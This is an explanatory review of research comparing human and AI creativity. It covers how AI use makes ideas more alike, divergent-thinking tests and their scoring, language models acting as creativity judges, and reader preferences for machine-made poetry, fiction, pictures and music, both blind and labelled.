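The loss of variety looks larger than the gain in creativity, but the estimate of that loss rests on only six comparisons from four studies. Removing the most extreme comparison shrinks it from 0.86 to 0.66. *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, a newer review by de Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), covers 61 effect sizes from 19 studies. Its conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), gives a smaller loss of 0.33 on a nearly identical scale. De Rooij and Biskjaer found more homogenization in tasks that restrict what counts as an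 answer than in open-ended ones. The smaller figure is probably the better estimate, though even a slight loss could add up when millions of people consult the same few models.

How people use the AI also matters. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) compared four ways of working in two creative domains, with 800 finished pieces in each. Variety fell sharply when people copied the AI's answers, because those answers were so alike. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* argues that dividing the work better between person and machine could keep the benefits while losing less variety.

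### Do the effects last?

If AI teaches people to be more creative, they should stay more creative after they stop using it. *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) tested this with 61 college students, some of whom used ChatGPT for creative tasks while the others worked alone. The ChatGPT users did better for five days. When they had to work without it on the seventh day, and again thirty days after the experiment, their performance fell back to its original level, but their ideas remained more alike than those of the other students.

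The first result is what one would expect from a tool, which helps people while they use it but doesn't necessarily improve what they can do without it. The lasting similarity is more worrying, because it suggests that the students had absorbed some patterns from ChatGPT's output. The study had only 61 students, though, so this finding needs to be replicated. De Rooij and Biskjaer also report signs that homogenization may continue after people stop working with AI.

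Most of these experiments compare a person using AI with a person working alone. McAuliffe (2026) reports in *Q&A* on a Penn State experiment that instead compared 68 pairs of people with 72 people who each worked with an AI chatbot. The partners took turns writing a story and doing the Alternate Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a brick. For each object, the human pairs listed around ten uses and the human-AI pairs around twelve. However, the AI used about 13 words per idea, while people used about three.

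The AI's ideas seemed more original only until the researchers accounted for the length of its answers. The human pairs' ideas were more varied, and the difference grew as the pairs kept working together. Even when the researchers left out the partner's contributions, people produced more varied ideas with another person than with the AI. Clin Lai, one of the researchers, suggests that people may have been less engaged when working with a machine, though the team presents this as only one possible interpretation.

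A chatbot could contribute to the collective brain as a very well-informed friend would, by giving its user access to an enormous amount of knowledge. But if everyone relies on the same chatbot, the network loses the separate lines of exploration that helped the partly connected groups in Derex and Boyd's experiment. AI would help the collective brain more if people consulted it in addition to other people rather than instead of them.

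The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked whether, over the next twenty years, AI will make people in the United States better or worse at four things, including thinking creatively. Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) publishes figures for the other three but not for creativity.

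The closest published answer is on problem-solving, which 72.7% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 48.6% of the public expect AI to improve. Most experts (58.3%) also expect people to get better at making difficult decisions. But 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters expect people to get worse at forming meaningful relationships. These answers can't replace the missing one, since solving a problem well doesn't require an original solution. If Henrich is right that innovation depends on connections between people, the expected decline in relationships is also relevant to creativity.

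Many of the experts canvassed for Imagining the Digital Future's *Experts' views on being human in 2035* noted that people like to take shortcuts, and worried that AI will greatly strengthen the habit. That would fit Lai's suggestion about engagement, but it is a prediction, not a measurement.

### Which human should count?

Once people create with AI, "human creativity" can mean what they do without it or what they do with it. In the town with the empty railway station, the median resident's list of ideas scored 50 and the model's scored 60. If a resident who uses the model scores 65, the model outscores the median resident working alone but not the resident working with it.

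A person working with AI can do worse than the AI alone, even though they could hand in its list unchanged, because people sometimes reject good suggestions or accept bad ones. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together often did worse than the better of the two alone, though collaboration had advantages in creating content. Holzner and colleagues mention research in which adding a person to AI-generated work brought no significant gain. If the resident and the model together also scored 60, the model would have raised the resident's score by ten points, but the resident would not have improved on the model's.

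A fair comparison needs three scores: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. The gap between the joint score and the person's score measures how much the machine helps, and the gap between the joint score and the machine's score measures how much the person still contributes. If a study reports only the joint score, readers can't tell whether the person's creativity or the machine's has improved.

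The problem is worse when measuring the rate of improvement. Suppose a new model raises the machine's score from 60 to 80 and the assisted resident's from 65 to 82, while the unaided resident stays at 50. Assisted human creativity has risen by 17 points, but the whole rise came from the machine. Counting it as human progress would make machines seem to be barely gaining on people, and would credit people with more progress as the machines improved.

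Testing only people who work without AI would avoid this, but they are becoming hard to find. Doshi and Hauser had to discard stories from writers in the human-only group who admitted using AI, and others may have used it without saying so. By 2046, most adults will probably have worked with AI for years, which could change how they think even when they work alone. If they are out of practice, their unaided scores will fall, and machines could overtake them without improving. Researchers could compare machines' work with human work from before language models, but the models have trained on much of that work, and later judges may find it dated.

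Comparing whole populations has the same difficulty. The town's residents originally produced 400 different ideas and the model only 40. If every resident consults the model before writing a list, the median list might improve while the number of different ideas falls to 150. The human lead in variety would shrink from 360 ideas to 110, even though the model had not become more creative.

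## How do machines score on psychological tests of creativity?

Psychological tests give people and machines the same short task, which makes it simple to compare a person working alone with a machine working alone. Most of them measure divergent thinking, the ability to produce many different ideas from one starting point, such as uses for a brick. They test everyday creativity at most, because answers to such tasks don't change a field. Most comparisons with language models use the Alternate Uses Task or the Divergent Association Task.

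### How the two tests work

*The Effect of Idea Elaboration on the Automatic Assessment of Idea Originality* (Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical version of the Alternate Uses Task. In it, 81 psychology students had three minutes to think of unusual uses for a shoe and another three for a fork. Two trained raters, who didn't know where the ideas came from, scored each one from 1 to 5 on how uncommon, remote from ordinary thinking and clever it was. A student in the less creative half suggested painting with the fork, while one in the more creative half suggested using it as a bridge for ants.

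A program scores the Divergent Association Task, the test that asks for ten unrelated nouns. It turns each word into a vector, a long list of numbers that reflects which other words tend to appear near that word in ordinary text. Words with similar uses get vectors that point in similar directions. The semantic distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their vectors, so it is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. Domanti and colleagues quote distances of 0.46 between "coffee" and "drink" and 0.93 between "coffee" and "write".

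*Beyond Divergent Creativity* sets out the full rule. The program takes the first seven valid words, meaning correctly spelled single common nouns, and finds the distance between every pair:

score = 100 × average distance over all pairs

Seven words make 21 pairs. Asking for ten words leaves room for three mistakes, and a list with fewer than seven valid words gets no score.

The arithmetic is easier to see with three words, which make three pairs. Suppose someone writes "cat", "dog" and "volcano", and the distances are 0.20 between cat and dog, 0.85 between cat and volcano, and 0.84 between dog and volcano. The average is 1.89 ÷ 3 = 0.63, so the score is 63. If "treaty" replaces "dog" and the three distances are 0.95, 0.85 and 0.90, the average is 0.90 and the score is 90.

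People who do well on this test also tend to do well on the Alternate Uses Task and on several problem-solving tests. Researchers chose this test for the largest comparisons because it is quick and needs no human raters.

### The two largest comparisons

The 100,000 people in the study by Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues were English speakers, balanced by age and sex, and the language models came out between January 2023 and June 2025. Each model wrote 500 lists. In the main comparison, GPT-4 scored above the human average and Google's GeminiPro about level with it. Vicuna, a far smaller model, beat some much larger ones. Every model scored higher when asked for words that differed from one another than when asked for any ten words, so the models were at least following the instructions. The top half of people, and not just the top tenth, scored higher on average than every model.

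GPT-4's scores rose with temperature across settings of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. At the highest setting it averaged 85.6, better than 72% of people. It also repeated words less often. In the main comparison, "microscope" had appeared in 70% of its lists and "elephant" in 60%.

A model can outscore 72% of people and still score below the top half because "the top half" here means that group's average. If scores follow a bell curve, that average is at about the 79th percentile, which means many people in the top half scored below GPT-4.

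The comparison is also biased against the models. The researchers chose the top half using the same scores they then compared with the model's, so some people were in it partly because they happened to do well that day. The model's figure is the average of all its lists. If people took the test twice and their two scores had a correlation of 0.7, the top half would drop from the 79th percentile to about the 71st on the second try, roughly level with GPT-4 at its highest temperature. The top tenth would drop from the 96th to the 89th and still be well ahead of it.

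Jay Olson, who devised the test and co-wrote the study, says in the University of Toronto's *AI more creative than most* that "there's a big chunk of people that can outperform them on this task".

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Vicuna write haikus (three-line poems), film synopses and flash fiction (very short stories). A program scored each text by the semantic distances between its words. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three tasks, but human-written haikus and synopses scored higher than either model's. The flash fiction comparison included only models. Raising the temperature increased GPT-4's scores for synopses and flash fiction but made no clear difference to its haikus.

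These results are weaker evidence than the word lists. The human writers probably had more training than the general public. Haikus are traditionally about nature, and the human ones strayed further from that subject, which may have raised their scores. On a second measure, of how varied and unpredictable a text is, people scored higher than machines on haikus but lower on synopses. Neither measure assesses how good a poem is.

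The other large comparison, *A preliminary, large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024), also used the Divergent Association Task. It appeared as a preprint in September 2024 and in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (Patel, Crossman and colleagues, 2026) reports that it covered 9,198 people and 215,542 observations of language models, and that people scored slightly higher on average. The preprint's abstract, under the title *A large-scale evaluation of the collaborative potential of human and machine creativity*, says that machines were no more creative on average than people, and that people were ahead among the highest scores.

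The two studies agree about the best people but seem to disagree about the average, which may be because they average different things. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues ranked each model separately, and some beat the human average while others didn't. If a study pools strong and weak models, their average can fall below the human average even when the best model is above it.

Both studies are old by AI standards. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues first posted their results in May 2024, and the newest model they later added came out in June 2025. The preprint by Wang and colleagues can't include any model newer than September 2024. GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, is more than a year newer than any model in the first study.

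### Why smaller studies disagree

Smaller studies have found people ahead, machines ahead and the two level. Domanti, Agnoli and colleagues (2026), in *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?*, list eight of them, including these six:

| People | Machines | Test | Who was more original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 psychology students | ChatGPT-3 | Alternate Uses Task | People |
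| 20 psychology students, in pairs | Ten chatbots | Alternate Uses Task | People |
| 100 online participants | Six chatbots | Alternate Uses Task | Level, though 9% of people beat the chatbots |
| 256 online participants | Three chatbots | Alternate Uses Task | Chatbots on average, but the best people matched or beat them |
| 24 undergraduates | GPT-4 | A Torrance test | GPT-4 |
| 151 online participants | GPT-4 | Three tests | GPT-4 |

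Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance. With 24 people, the margin of error on the human average is about 0.4 standard deviations either way, so a model exactly as good as the average person could appear to beat from 34% to 66% of people. With 100,000 people, the margin is less than a hundredth of a standard deviation.

Scores also depend on the instructions. GPT-4's score on the word test rose when Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues told it to choose words with varied origins, but fell when they told it to use opposites, because words like "light" and "darkness" appear in similar contexts. A model may also have seen the test before, since the Alternate Uses Task is decades old and sample answers are online. The human participants were often paid online volunteers, who may not have tried very hard.

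Models also produce more ideas than people. In the fork and shoe experiment, ChatGPT-4o produced about 44 ideas per session and each student about 16. If a researcher adds up points for every original idea, the model can score higher just by giving more answers. *Evaluation of Large Language Models as Tools, Models, and Partners* (Huang, Liu and Yang, 2026), a review of research up to June 2026, concludes that models beat the average person in most independent comparisons, but it lists the number of answers as one reason for caution. The reported advantage ranges from 0.5 to 2.6 standard deviations. At the low end, the average model answer would beat 69% of people, and at the high end more than 99%. This wide range suggests that the studies aren't all measuring the same thing.

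*The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* (Hubert, Awa and Zabelina, 2024), the 151-person study in the table, found GPT-4 more original than people even after controlling for the number of answers. But a program scored the originality of the answers, and such programs may favour the way language models write.

Domanti and colleagues tested this on the fork and shoe ideas. ChatGPT-4o itself scored them, as did two specialised programs, OCSAI and CLAUS, which had been trained on thousands of human-rated answers. Language models often embellish their ideas. Where a person might write "plant pot", a model may suggest a portable Zen garden and describe its fine sand, pebbles and toothpick rake. So the researchers also had the programs score the core idea alone, such as "portable Zen garden".

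| Scorer and material | ChatGPT-4o's ideas | More creative half of students | Less creative half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters, full answers | 1.99 | 2.11 | 1.96 |
| ChatGPT-4o, full answers | 3.49 | 3.07 | 2.37 |
| ChatGPT-4o, core ideas | 2.06 | 2.78 | 2.04 |
| OCSAI, full answers | 2.87 | 2.70 | 2.62 |
| OCSAI, core ideas | 2.77 | 2.80 | 2.46 |

All three programs ranked ChatGPT-4o first on the full answers. On the core ideas, all three ranked the more creative students above ChatGPT-4o, although OCSAI's difference could have been due to chance. The human raters had already ranked those students first on the full answers, but by only 0.12 points on a five-point scale.

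It's still unclear how much of the machines' lead in originality comes from longer answers. Domanti and colleagues report that Vikram Arora and colleagues also cut answers down to their core ideas, and that OCSAI still rated the machines' ideas as more original. The human raters in the fork and shoe experiment didn't score the core ideas, so it can't show how much length sways people. But the Penn State experiment with human and human-AI pairs also suggests that length matters, since the AI's lead in originality disappeared once the researchers allowed for it.

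Programs that learned to score human ideas may also score machine ideas inaccurately. OCSAI's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the human raters' when it scored only the students' answers, and at 0.28 when it also scored ChatGPT-4o's. Earlier research on OCSAI had found correlations as high as 0.81.

### Can a machine judge creativity?

Even when people wrote all the ideas, Lyu and colleagues found only moderate agreement between machine and human judges. GPT-4.1 mini agreed most with the human judges, with a correlation of 0.52, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite agreed least, at 0.41. At a correlation of 0.5, one set of ratings accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the other.

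The models that recognised more of the standards people use also agreed with people more. GPT-4.1 mini treated 20 of the 26 standards as important, while Gemini treated 11 as important. All six models put novelty first and gave less weight to usefulness. A creativity test with a machine judge is therefore likely to favour strange ideas over ones that would work.

Machines may be fairer judges of creativity than people in one respect. Lyu and colleagues had 1,195 people and the six models rate products from the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, sometimes with an extra sentence about the product's reputation or market. A sentence about a prestigious brand raised people's ratings by 0.29 points, and one about fashionability raised them by 0.33. Each raised the models' ratings by only 0.01. Someone who wants to know how creative an idea is, regardless of who is selling it, might therefore prefer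 the models' ratings.

### Does a high score mean the same for a machine?

A good score on the word test might predict other creative abilities in a person but not in a machine. Similarly, grip strength is a good sign of overall strength in people, but a bench vice grips harder than any person and can't lift anything.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (January 2026) tested for this problem by comparing models' answers under the normal instructions with random nouns, and with the same models' answers when told to maximize their score on the test. No family of models outscored the random nouns at any temperature, and most families scored higher when told to maximize their score.

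The result depends partly on which word vectors the program uses. The original vectors tend to exaggerate distances for rare words, so a list of obscure nouns can score well without being especially varied. The researchers switched to vectors that are less prone to this. When they used the original vectors, they got the same ranking of models as Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues.

Random nouns score well because the test doesn't measure whether the words are useful. That matters less for people. When a person writes "cat", words like "dog" and "milk" come to mind, so finding seven unrelated words takes a wide search of memory. The same kind of search helps people find a new use for a fork. A program that picks words at random doesn't have to search, so its score doesn't show whether it could find a new use for anything.

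Language models are somewhere between the person and the random program. They follow the instructions, and their other answers make sense. But random nouns can outscore GPT-4 on this test, so beating the average person on it is weak evidence that a model is more creative.

*Beyond Divergent Creativity* proposes a version of the test that gives a cue word and asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible but still related to the cue. For the cue "unity", Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". The program scores the distances between the words as before, and separately scores how close they are to the cue. A model's result counts only if its words are closer to the cue than random nouns are.

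Every model passed that check on a set of 539 cues. Smaller, faster models generally scored highest, while larger, more advanced ones stayed closer to the cue and gave less varied words. The researchers suspect that scaling models up and training them to be helpful and safe makes their answers more predictable, but they didn't test this directly.

The new test improves on the original but has its own weakness. A list can easily be more relevant than random nouns, and after that only variety counts, so the ranking favours models that stay only loosely on the subject. The researchers also collected only 99 lists from 11 people, which is too few to tell whether people or models do better.

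Some evidence suggests that scores on the Alternate Uses Task reflect something relevant inside a model. *Large Language Models Align with the Human Brain during Creative Thinking* (Ismayilzada, Luchini and colleagues, 2026) compared brain scans of 170 people thinking of creative uses for objects with patterns inside language models given the same objects. It tested whether objects that produced similar patterns in the brain also did so in the model. In two brain networks involved in creative thinking, the match was closer for models whose ideas scored as more original.

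But another language model scored the ideas, and the relationship weakened once the models began writing their answers. A similar pattern of activity also doesn't show that a model and a person reach their ideas in the same way. The finding makes it less likely that the scores are meaningless for machines, but it doesn't show that they mean the same thing as they do for people.

### Are newer models more creative?

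The most direct evidence on how machines' scores have changed over time is the August 2026 study by Patel and colleagues, who tested 68 models released by 12 companies between March 2023 and July 2026. Each model did the Alternate Uses Task for ten objects and answered 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots.

The researchers divided the models into nine groups by release date. Within each group, they measured the semantic distance between the answers that different companies' models gave to the same question. On the Alternate Uses Task, the average distance fell from about 0.50 in the oldest group to below 0.40 in the newest. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32, mostly since 2025.

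Some companies had released many more models than others, so the researchers repeated the analysis 1,000 times, each time with one randomly chosen model per company in each group. The distance fell every time, on both sets of questions. The objection to the earlier hivemind study was that answers to the same question always resemble each other, but that can't explain why the resemblance has grown.

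Patel and colleagues call their analysis preliminary, and there are other reasons for caution. They turned each model's whole list of uses into a single vector, so lists might look more alike because the models now write at similar lengths or in a similar style, even if the ideas are as different as before. Each model also answered each question only once. Still, the result fits the drop in variety from GPT-4o to GPT-5.6 Sol in the fitness study.

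Patel and colleagues measured how alike language models' answers were but never scored how good or original they were. Their study is therefore about collective capacity and can't show whether individual scores have risen, so it doesn't establish that models are becoming less creative, as the paper suggests. Suppose the residents of the town with the empty railway station consult models from ten companies. In 2023, the models propose ten different mediocre ideas, and in 2026 they all propose the same excellent one. Each model has become more creative, but together they offer less choice.

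Evidence on individual scores is thinner and mixed. Domanti and colleagues cite earlier research that found models improving at divergent thinking over time, and GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 on all three writing tasks. But later versions of GPT-4 did not consistently improve on the word test. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* tested 35 models on the word test and on writing film plots, and found that gains shrank with model size, not with release date. Newer models can improve through better training without getting larger.

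Even a flat trend on the word test would be hard to interpret, because a model could become far more creative and barely gain a point. Random nouns already outscore every model tested in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, and choosing words more thoughtfully can't push the distances between them much higher.

The Alternate Uses Task leaves more room for improvement when people score it, because human raters gave ChatGPT-4o an average of only 1.99 out of 5. A better study of the trend could use the 668 lists of uses that Patel and colleagues collected from models released over more than three years. Researchers could mix in lists written by people and have human judges score the core ideas without knowing the source of each list, to find out whether newer models are catching up.

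## Do people value machine-made art as highly as human art?

A finished poem or picture tests more than a list of uses for a brick does, because judges can also see how well the idea is carried out. In blind comparisons, people often like machine-made work as much as human work, and sometimes more. Trained judges are harder to please, and ratings usually fall when people learn that a machine made the work.

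### Poetry

The best-known comparison is *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably* (2024), by Brian Porter and Edouard Machery. They asked ChatGPT-3.5, already outdated, for short poems in the style of ten poets, including Geoffrey Chaucer, Walt Whitman and Sylvia Plath. They kept the first five poems it wrote for each poet, good or bad.

In the experiment on quality, each participant rated five human poems and five by ChatGPT. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reanalysed the answers of the 230 people who did not know who had written the poems. On a seven-point scale, these readers rated the quality of the machine poems at 5.30 on average and the human poems at 4.18. They guessed authorship correctly 47.3% of the time, slightly worse than chance, because they took the machine poems for human work more often than they did the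 human poems.

The computer scientist Ernest Davis read all fifty machine poems and, in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal* (2024), reports finding hardly an original thought, metaphor or phrase in them. One poem copies the opening of Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 consist of four-line stanzas, nearly all with simple rhymes. Davis shows that a rule based only on stanza and rhyme can sort the human poems from the machine ones with about 88% accuracy, so readers could have told them apart if they had known what to look for.

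Davis accepts Porter and Machery's explanation that people preferred the machine poems because they were easier to understand. In a companion experiment on guessing authorship, 90.4% of participants read poetry a few times a year at most, though participants with more experience guessed no better. Davis adds that most of the chosen poets are difficult, and that Tennyson or Kipling might have done better with the same readers.

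### Short fiction

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports a more demanding test, in which trained writers were both competitors and judges. Twenty-eight writers from leading American creative writing programmes and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. For each passage, the writers and models received the same instructions, which contained twenty samples of the author's work, a description of the style and a detailed summary of the passage's content.

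The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o, meaning they trained it further on specific examples. They bought the books of 30 of the authors, all living, and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. They had GPT-4o describe what happened in each passage, then trained a separate copy of the model for each author to turn those descriptions back into the author's own words. They excluded from the training the passage that the competitors had to recreate.

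The same 28 writers and 516 college-educated lay readers compared the passages in pairs without knowing who or what had written them. No writer judged their own work. For each pair, the judges chose either the better-written passage or the one closer in style to the author's original.

The study reports the results as odds ratios. If the machine's passage wins 70% of comparisons, its odds of winning are 70 to 30 and the other passage's are 30 to 70, so the ratio is (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70), or about 5.4. A ratio of 1 means a tie. The table gives each odds ratio with the corresponding share of wins.

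| Machine text and question | Machine wins, trained writers judging | Machine wins, lay readers judging |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, writing quality | 27% (odds ratio 0.13) | 57% (1.82) |
| Prompted, closeness to the author's style | 29% (0.16) | 51% (1.06) |
| Fine-tuned, writing quality | 58% (1.87) | 70% (5.42) |
| Fine-tuned, closeness to the author's style | 74% (8.16) | 80% (16.65) |

Trained writers clearly preferred their peers' writing to the prompted models' writing, but they slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' writing to their peers' writing. The 95% confidence interval for the second preference is about 52% to 63%, so the fine-tuned models' lead in quality could be very small, though their lead in imitating style is much clearer.

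On average, lay readers preferred the machine's writing in both conditions, but they hardly agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement, their agreement about quality was 0.08 for prompted text and 0.12 for fine-tuned text, compared with 0.41 and 0.67 among the trained writers.

The trained writers and 131 lay judges in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) also gave different written reasons for their choices. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity. Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives, and how imagery and sentence structure served the meaning.

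### Why did fine-tuning change the result?

Sample passages in a prompt give the model something to imitate, but they don't change the numbers inside it, so its usual habits can persist. Fine-tuning changes those numbers, which makes the author's typical word choices more probable at every step.

Pangram, a program that detects machine-written text, identified 97% of the prompted passages as machine-made but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Trained writers were least likely to prefer the prompted passages that Pangram rated most likely to be machine-made. Chakrabarty and colleagues estimate that clichés accounted for 16.4% of this effect before fine-tuning and a share indistinguishable from zero afterward. Together, the three style features they analyzed, including clichés, explained only about a quarter of the effect before fine-tuning. The reduction in clichés therefore explains part of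 the trained writers' change in preference, but most of that change remains unexplained.

The fine-tuned models also produced only one passage for each of the 30 authors, so this half of the study rests on 30 machine-written passages. The human competitors were imitating the authors too. The researchers left out the authors' own passages because readers might have recognised them. A win therefore means, for example, that the machine imitated Han Kang better than a trained writer did, which is much easier than writing better than she does.

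Chakrabarty and colleagues cite a New York Times quiz that found a smaller preference among general readers. More than 86,000 people compared human and machine passages, and 54% preferred the machine's. The three models in the main study date from 2024, so its results for prompted text may understate what current models can do.

### Pictures and music

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten showed readers 50 pictures, 26 of them made by AI, and asked which ones a person had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median participant got 60% right. Chen and colleagues analysed the answers of 9,152 people who also named a favourite, and found that 55.6% of the favourites were AI-made, compared with 52% of all the pictures.

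That is close to a tie, but the AI pictures had been selected for quality. Enthusiasts who make AI art submitted them, and the organiser removed any with obvious faults. The test therefore compared respected human work with some of the best pictures people had got from image generators.

AI does worse when people give it less help. *Stable diffusion models reveal a persisting human and AI gap* (2025) combined ratings of liking, vividness, originality, aesthetics and interest into one creativity score. Visual artists' images scored 0.42 points higher than non-artists' images, 0.51 higher than images AI made from human ideas, and 0.97 higher than images AI made without them. The difference between non-artists and AI with human ideas was small enough to be due to chance. As in the study of fitness product ideas, AI matched ordinary people only when people gave it something to work with.

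Small comparisons also depend heavily on which pictures the researchers choose. In *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), two AI paintings averaged 3.3 out of 5 and two human paintings averaged 3.2, but the AI painting scored clearly higher in one pair and clearly lower in the other.

The evidence on music is thinner. *Generating rhythm game music with jukebox* compared eight human excerpts with eight by Jukebox, an older model. Its 32 respondents rated the human music as more musical, at 3.83 against 2.85. In *Echoes of Humanity* (Figueiredo, Martinelli and colleagues, 2025), listeners tried to pick out the machine's song from a pair, using songs that people had made with Suno, a newer commercial music generator. They did this more reliably when the two songs were similar. But the experiment measured recognition, and someone can recognise a machine's song and still prefer it.

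### What happens when people know that a machine made it?

Researchers measure the effect of a label by keeping the work the same and changing only what people believe about its maker. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 book that retells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took thirty of the retellings in English translation and had GPT-4 write a rival version of each. For each pair, 556 people chose the version that better matched the intended style, such as a sonnet or a dream.

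| What the judges knew | People chose GPT-4's version | AI models chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the authors | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| The correct authors | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| The authors, but swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels made a difference of 13.7 percentage points among people, though some of that may have been due to Queneau's fame, since the human label included his name. The thirteen AI models that judged the same texts were even more biased, with a difference of 34.3 points, and they stayed biased when the labels said only "AI-authored" and "Human-authored". By contrast, a prestigious brand had hardly affected language models' ratings of Kickstarter products.

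The largest set of experiments on AI labels found a smaller but persistent effect. In *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, Manav Raj, Justin Berg and Rob Seamans report sixteen experiments with 27,491 people. Participants rated creative writing lower when they believed that AI had written it or helped to write it, partly because it then seemed less authentic. Ratings fell by an average of 6.2%, according to Michigan Ross, the business school where Berg works. The researchers tried to remove the effect by describing the program as highly capable, or by giving it a name and a gender, but nothing worked reliably, according to PsyPost's *people consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*.

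One smaller experiment found no reliable effect. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) gave 254 people one of two very short stories by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Readers who thought a person had written the story rated it 4.72 out of 7 on average, and those who knew AI had written it rated it 4.52. This drop of about 4% is close to the average in the larger project, but the experiment had too few readers to distinguish it from chance. Readers who saw no label gave the lowest average rating, 4.37, which a simple penalty for AI wouldn't explain.

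The label had a much clearer effect on how long readers thought the story had taken to write. The typical guess was 148 minutes with the human label and 6 minutes with the AI label. Readers who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy the story more, even when they knew that AI had written it. People may therefore be rewarding effort, or they may assume that a story they enjoyed took longer to write.

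### Are people judging the work or its maker?

*Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes an experiment in which 565 people rated identical paintings lower for liking, beauty and novelty when they were labeled as AI-made. Changing the label doesn't change how novel a painting is, so these ratings partly reflect what people think of the maker.

Blind ratings are the fairer measure of creativity, but people can reasonably value art for other reasons, such as the effort behind it or a connection with the person who made it. A child's drawing is worth more to its parents than an identical drawing by a stranger. Ratings also can't settle the philosophical question of whether art must come from intention and experience.

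Blind comparisons don't remove beliefs about the maker, because people still guess whether a person or AI made each work. In the picture test, people thought their own favourite was human-made 76.6% of the time, while others thought so of the same pictures only 54.6% of the time. The link between favouring a picture and thinking it human-made was about equally strong for AI-made and human-made favourites. It held even among the people who most disliked AI art. Of these, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, and four in five of those believed a person had made it.

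Chen and colleagues suggest two main explanations. People may enjoy a work more because they think a person made it, or they may take their enjoyment as a sign that a person did. Their data can't distinguish between them. In the poetry study, poems that readers believed to be human scored 0.89 points higher than poems they believed to be machine-made. The gap was about the same, at 0.81 points, when other participants were told that either a named poet or an AI program had written the poems.

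Those figures also allow a rough estimate of how honest labels might change the poetry result. The machine poems led by 1.12 points when readers were told nothing about who wrote them. If a label simply took 0.81 points off that lead, the machine poems would still be ahead, but only by about 0.3.

### Is the preferred work more creative?

A work can be popular without being original. Porter and Machery asked how original each poem was, but someone who reads a few poems a year can judge only whether a poem is new to them. A reader who had never read *Macbeth* might credit a machine with inventing a line it had copied from the play.

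Readers misjudged poems long before machines wrote any. For *Practical Criticism* (1929), the critic I. A. Richards gave his students thirteen poems without the poets' names. In George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students liked a sentimental ballad fairly well but not a magnificent sonnet by John Donne. Lay preference is therefore weak evidence that ChatGPT is the better poet. The result is also a reason not to rely too much on expert judges, since Richards's students were presumably better read than most people.

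The fiction experiments used better judges but set a narrower task. The instructions specified both the style and the events, so the machine only had to write the sentences. In Boden's terms, this is exploratory creativity within a style someone else created. The same is true of the Queneau experiment. GPT-4 could match Queneau's individual retellings, but he had come up with the more original idea of telling one dull story 99 times.

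A defender of machine art can reply that people learn by imitation too. Chakrabarty and Dhillon mention the American author Benjamin Nugent, who said he spent much of his twenties trying to write like George Saunders. Saunders, who teaches writing, has said his students arrive imitating other writers. The trained writers in the experiment were also imitating, and nobody would call their work uncreative for that reason. Human art also has to please an audience made up mostly of lay readers.

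This reply works for everyday creativity and for much professional work. If a competent passage in a borrowed style counts as creative when a student writes it, it should also count when a machine does. But this doesn't make machines equal to the best people, since the authors in the experiment were worth imitating only because they had developed their own styles. Saunders's students may go on to do the same. The researchers trained each fine-tuned model to reproduce one existing style, so the experiment didn't test whether a model can develop a new one. To test that, researchers could ask models and experienced writers for work in a style of their own, and have experts judge how new it is without knowing who or what wrote it.

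They would also need longer work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon argue that a short passage isolates the voice and quality that a writer has to sustain throughout a book, but they acknowledge that 450 words may not reflect plot, structure or character development. They wrote that language models could not yet keep a long narrative coherent and well plotted on their own, but thought it was only a matter of time before they could. People can already build a book from short machine-written passages, though they may be supplying the structure themselves.

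## Can machines find new ideas in mathematics and science?

A proof is valid or invalid whatever its readers think of it, so taste and labels cause fewer problems in judging mathematics than in comparing art. Games have the same advantage because their rules determine who wins. In fields like these, a machine can test whether a strange idea works.

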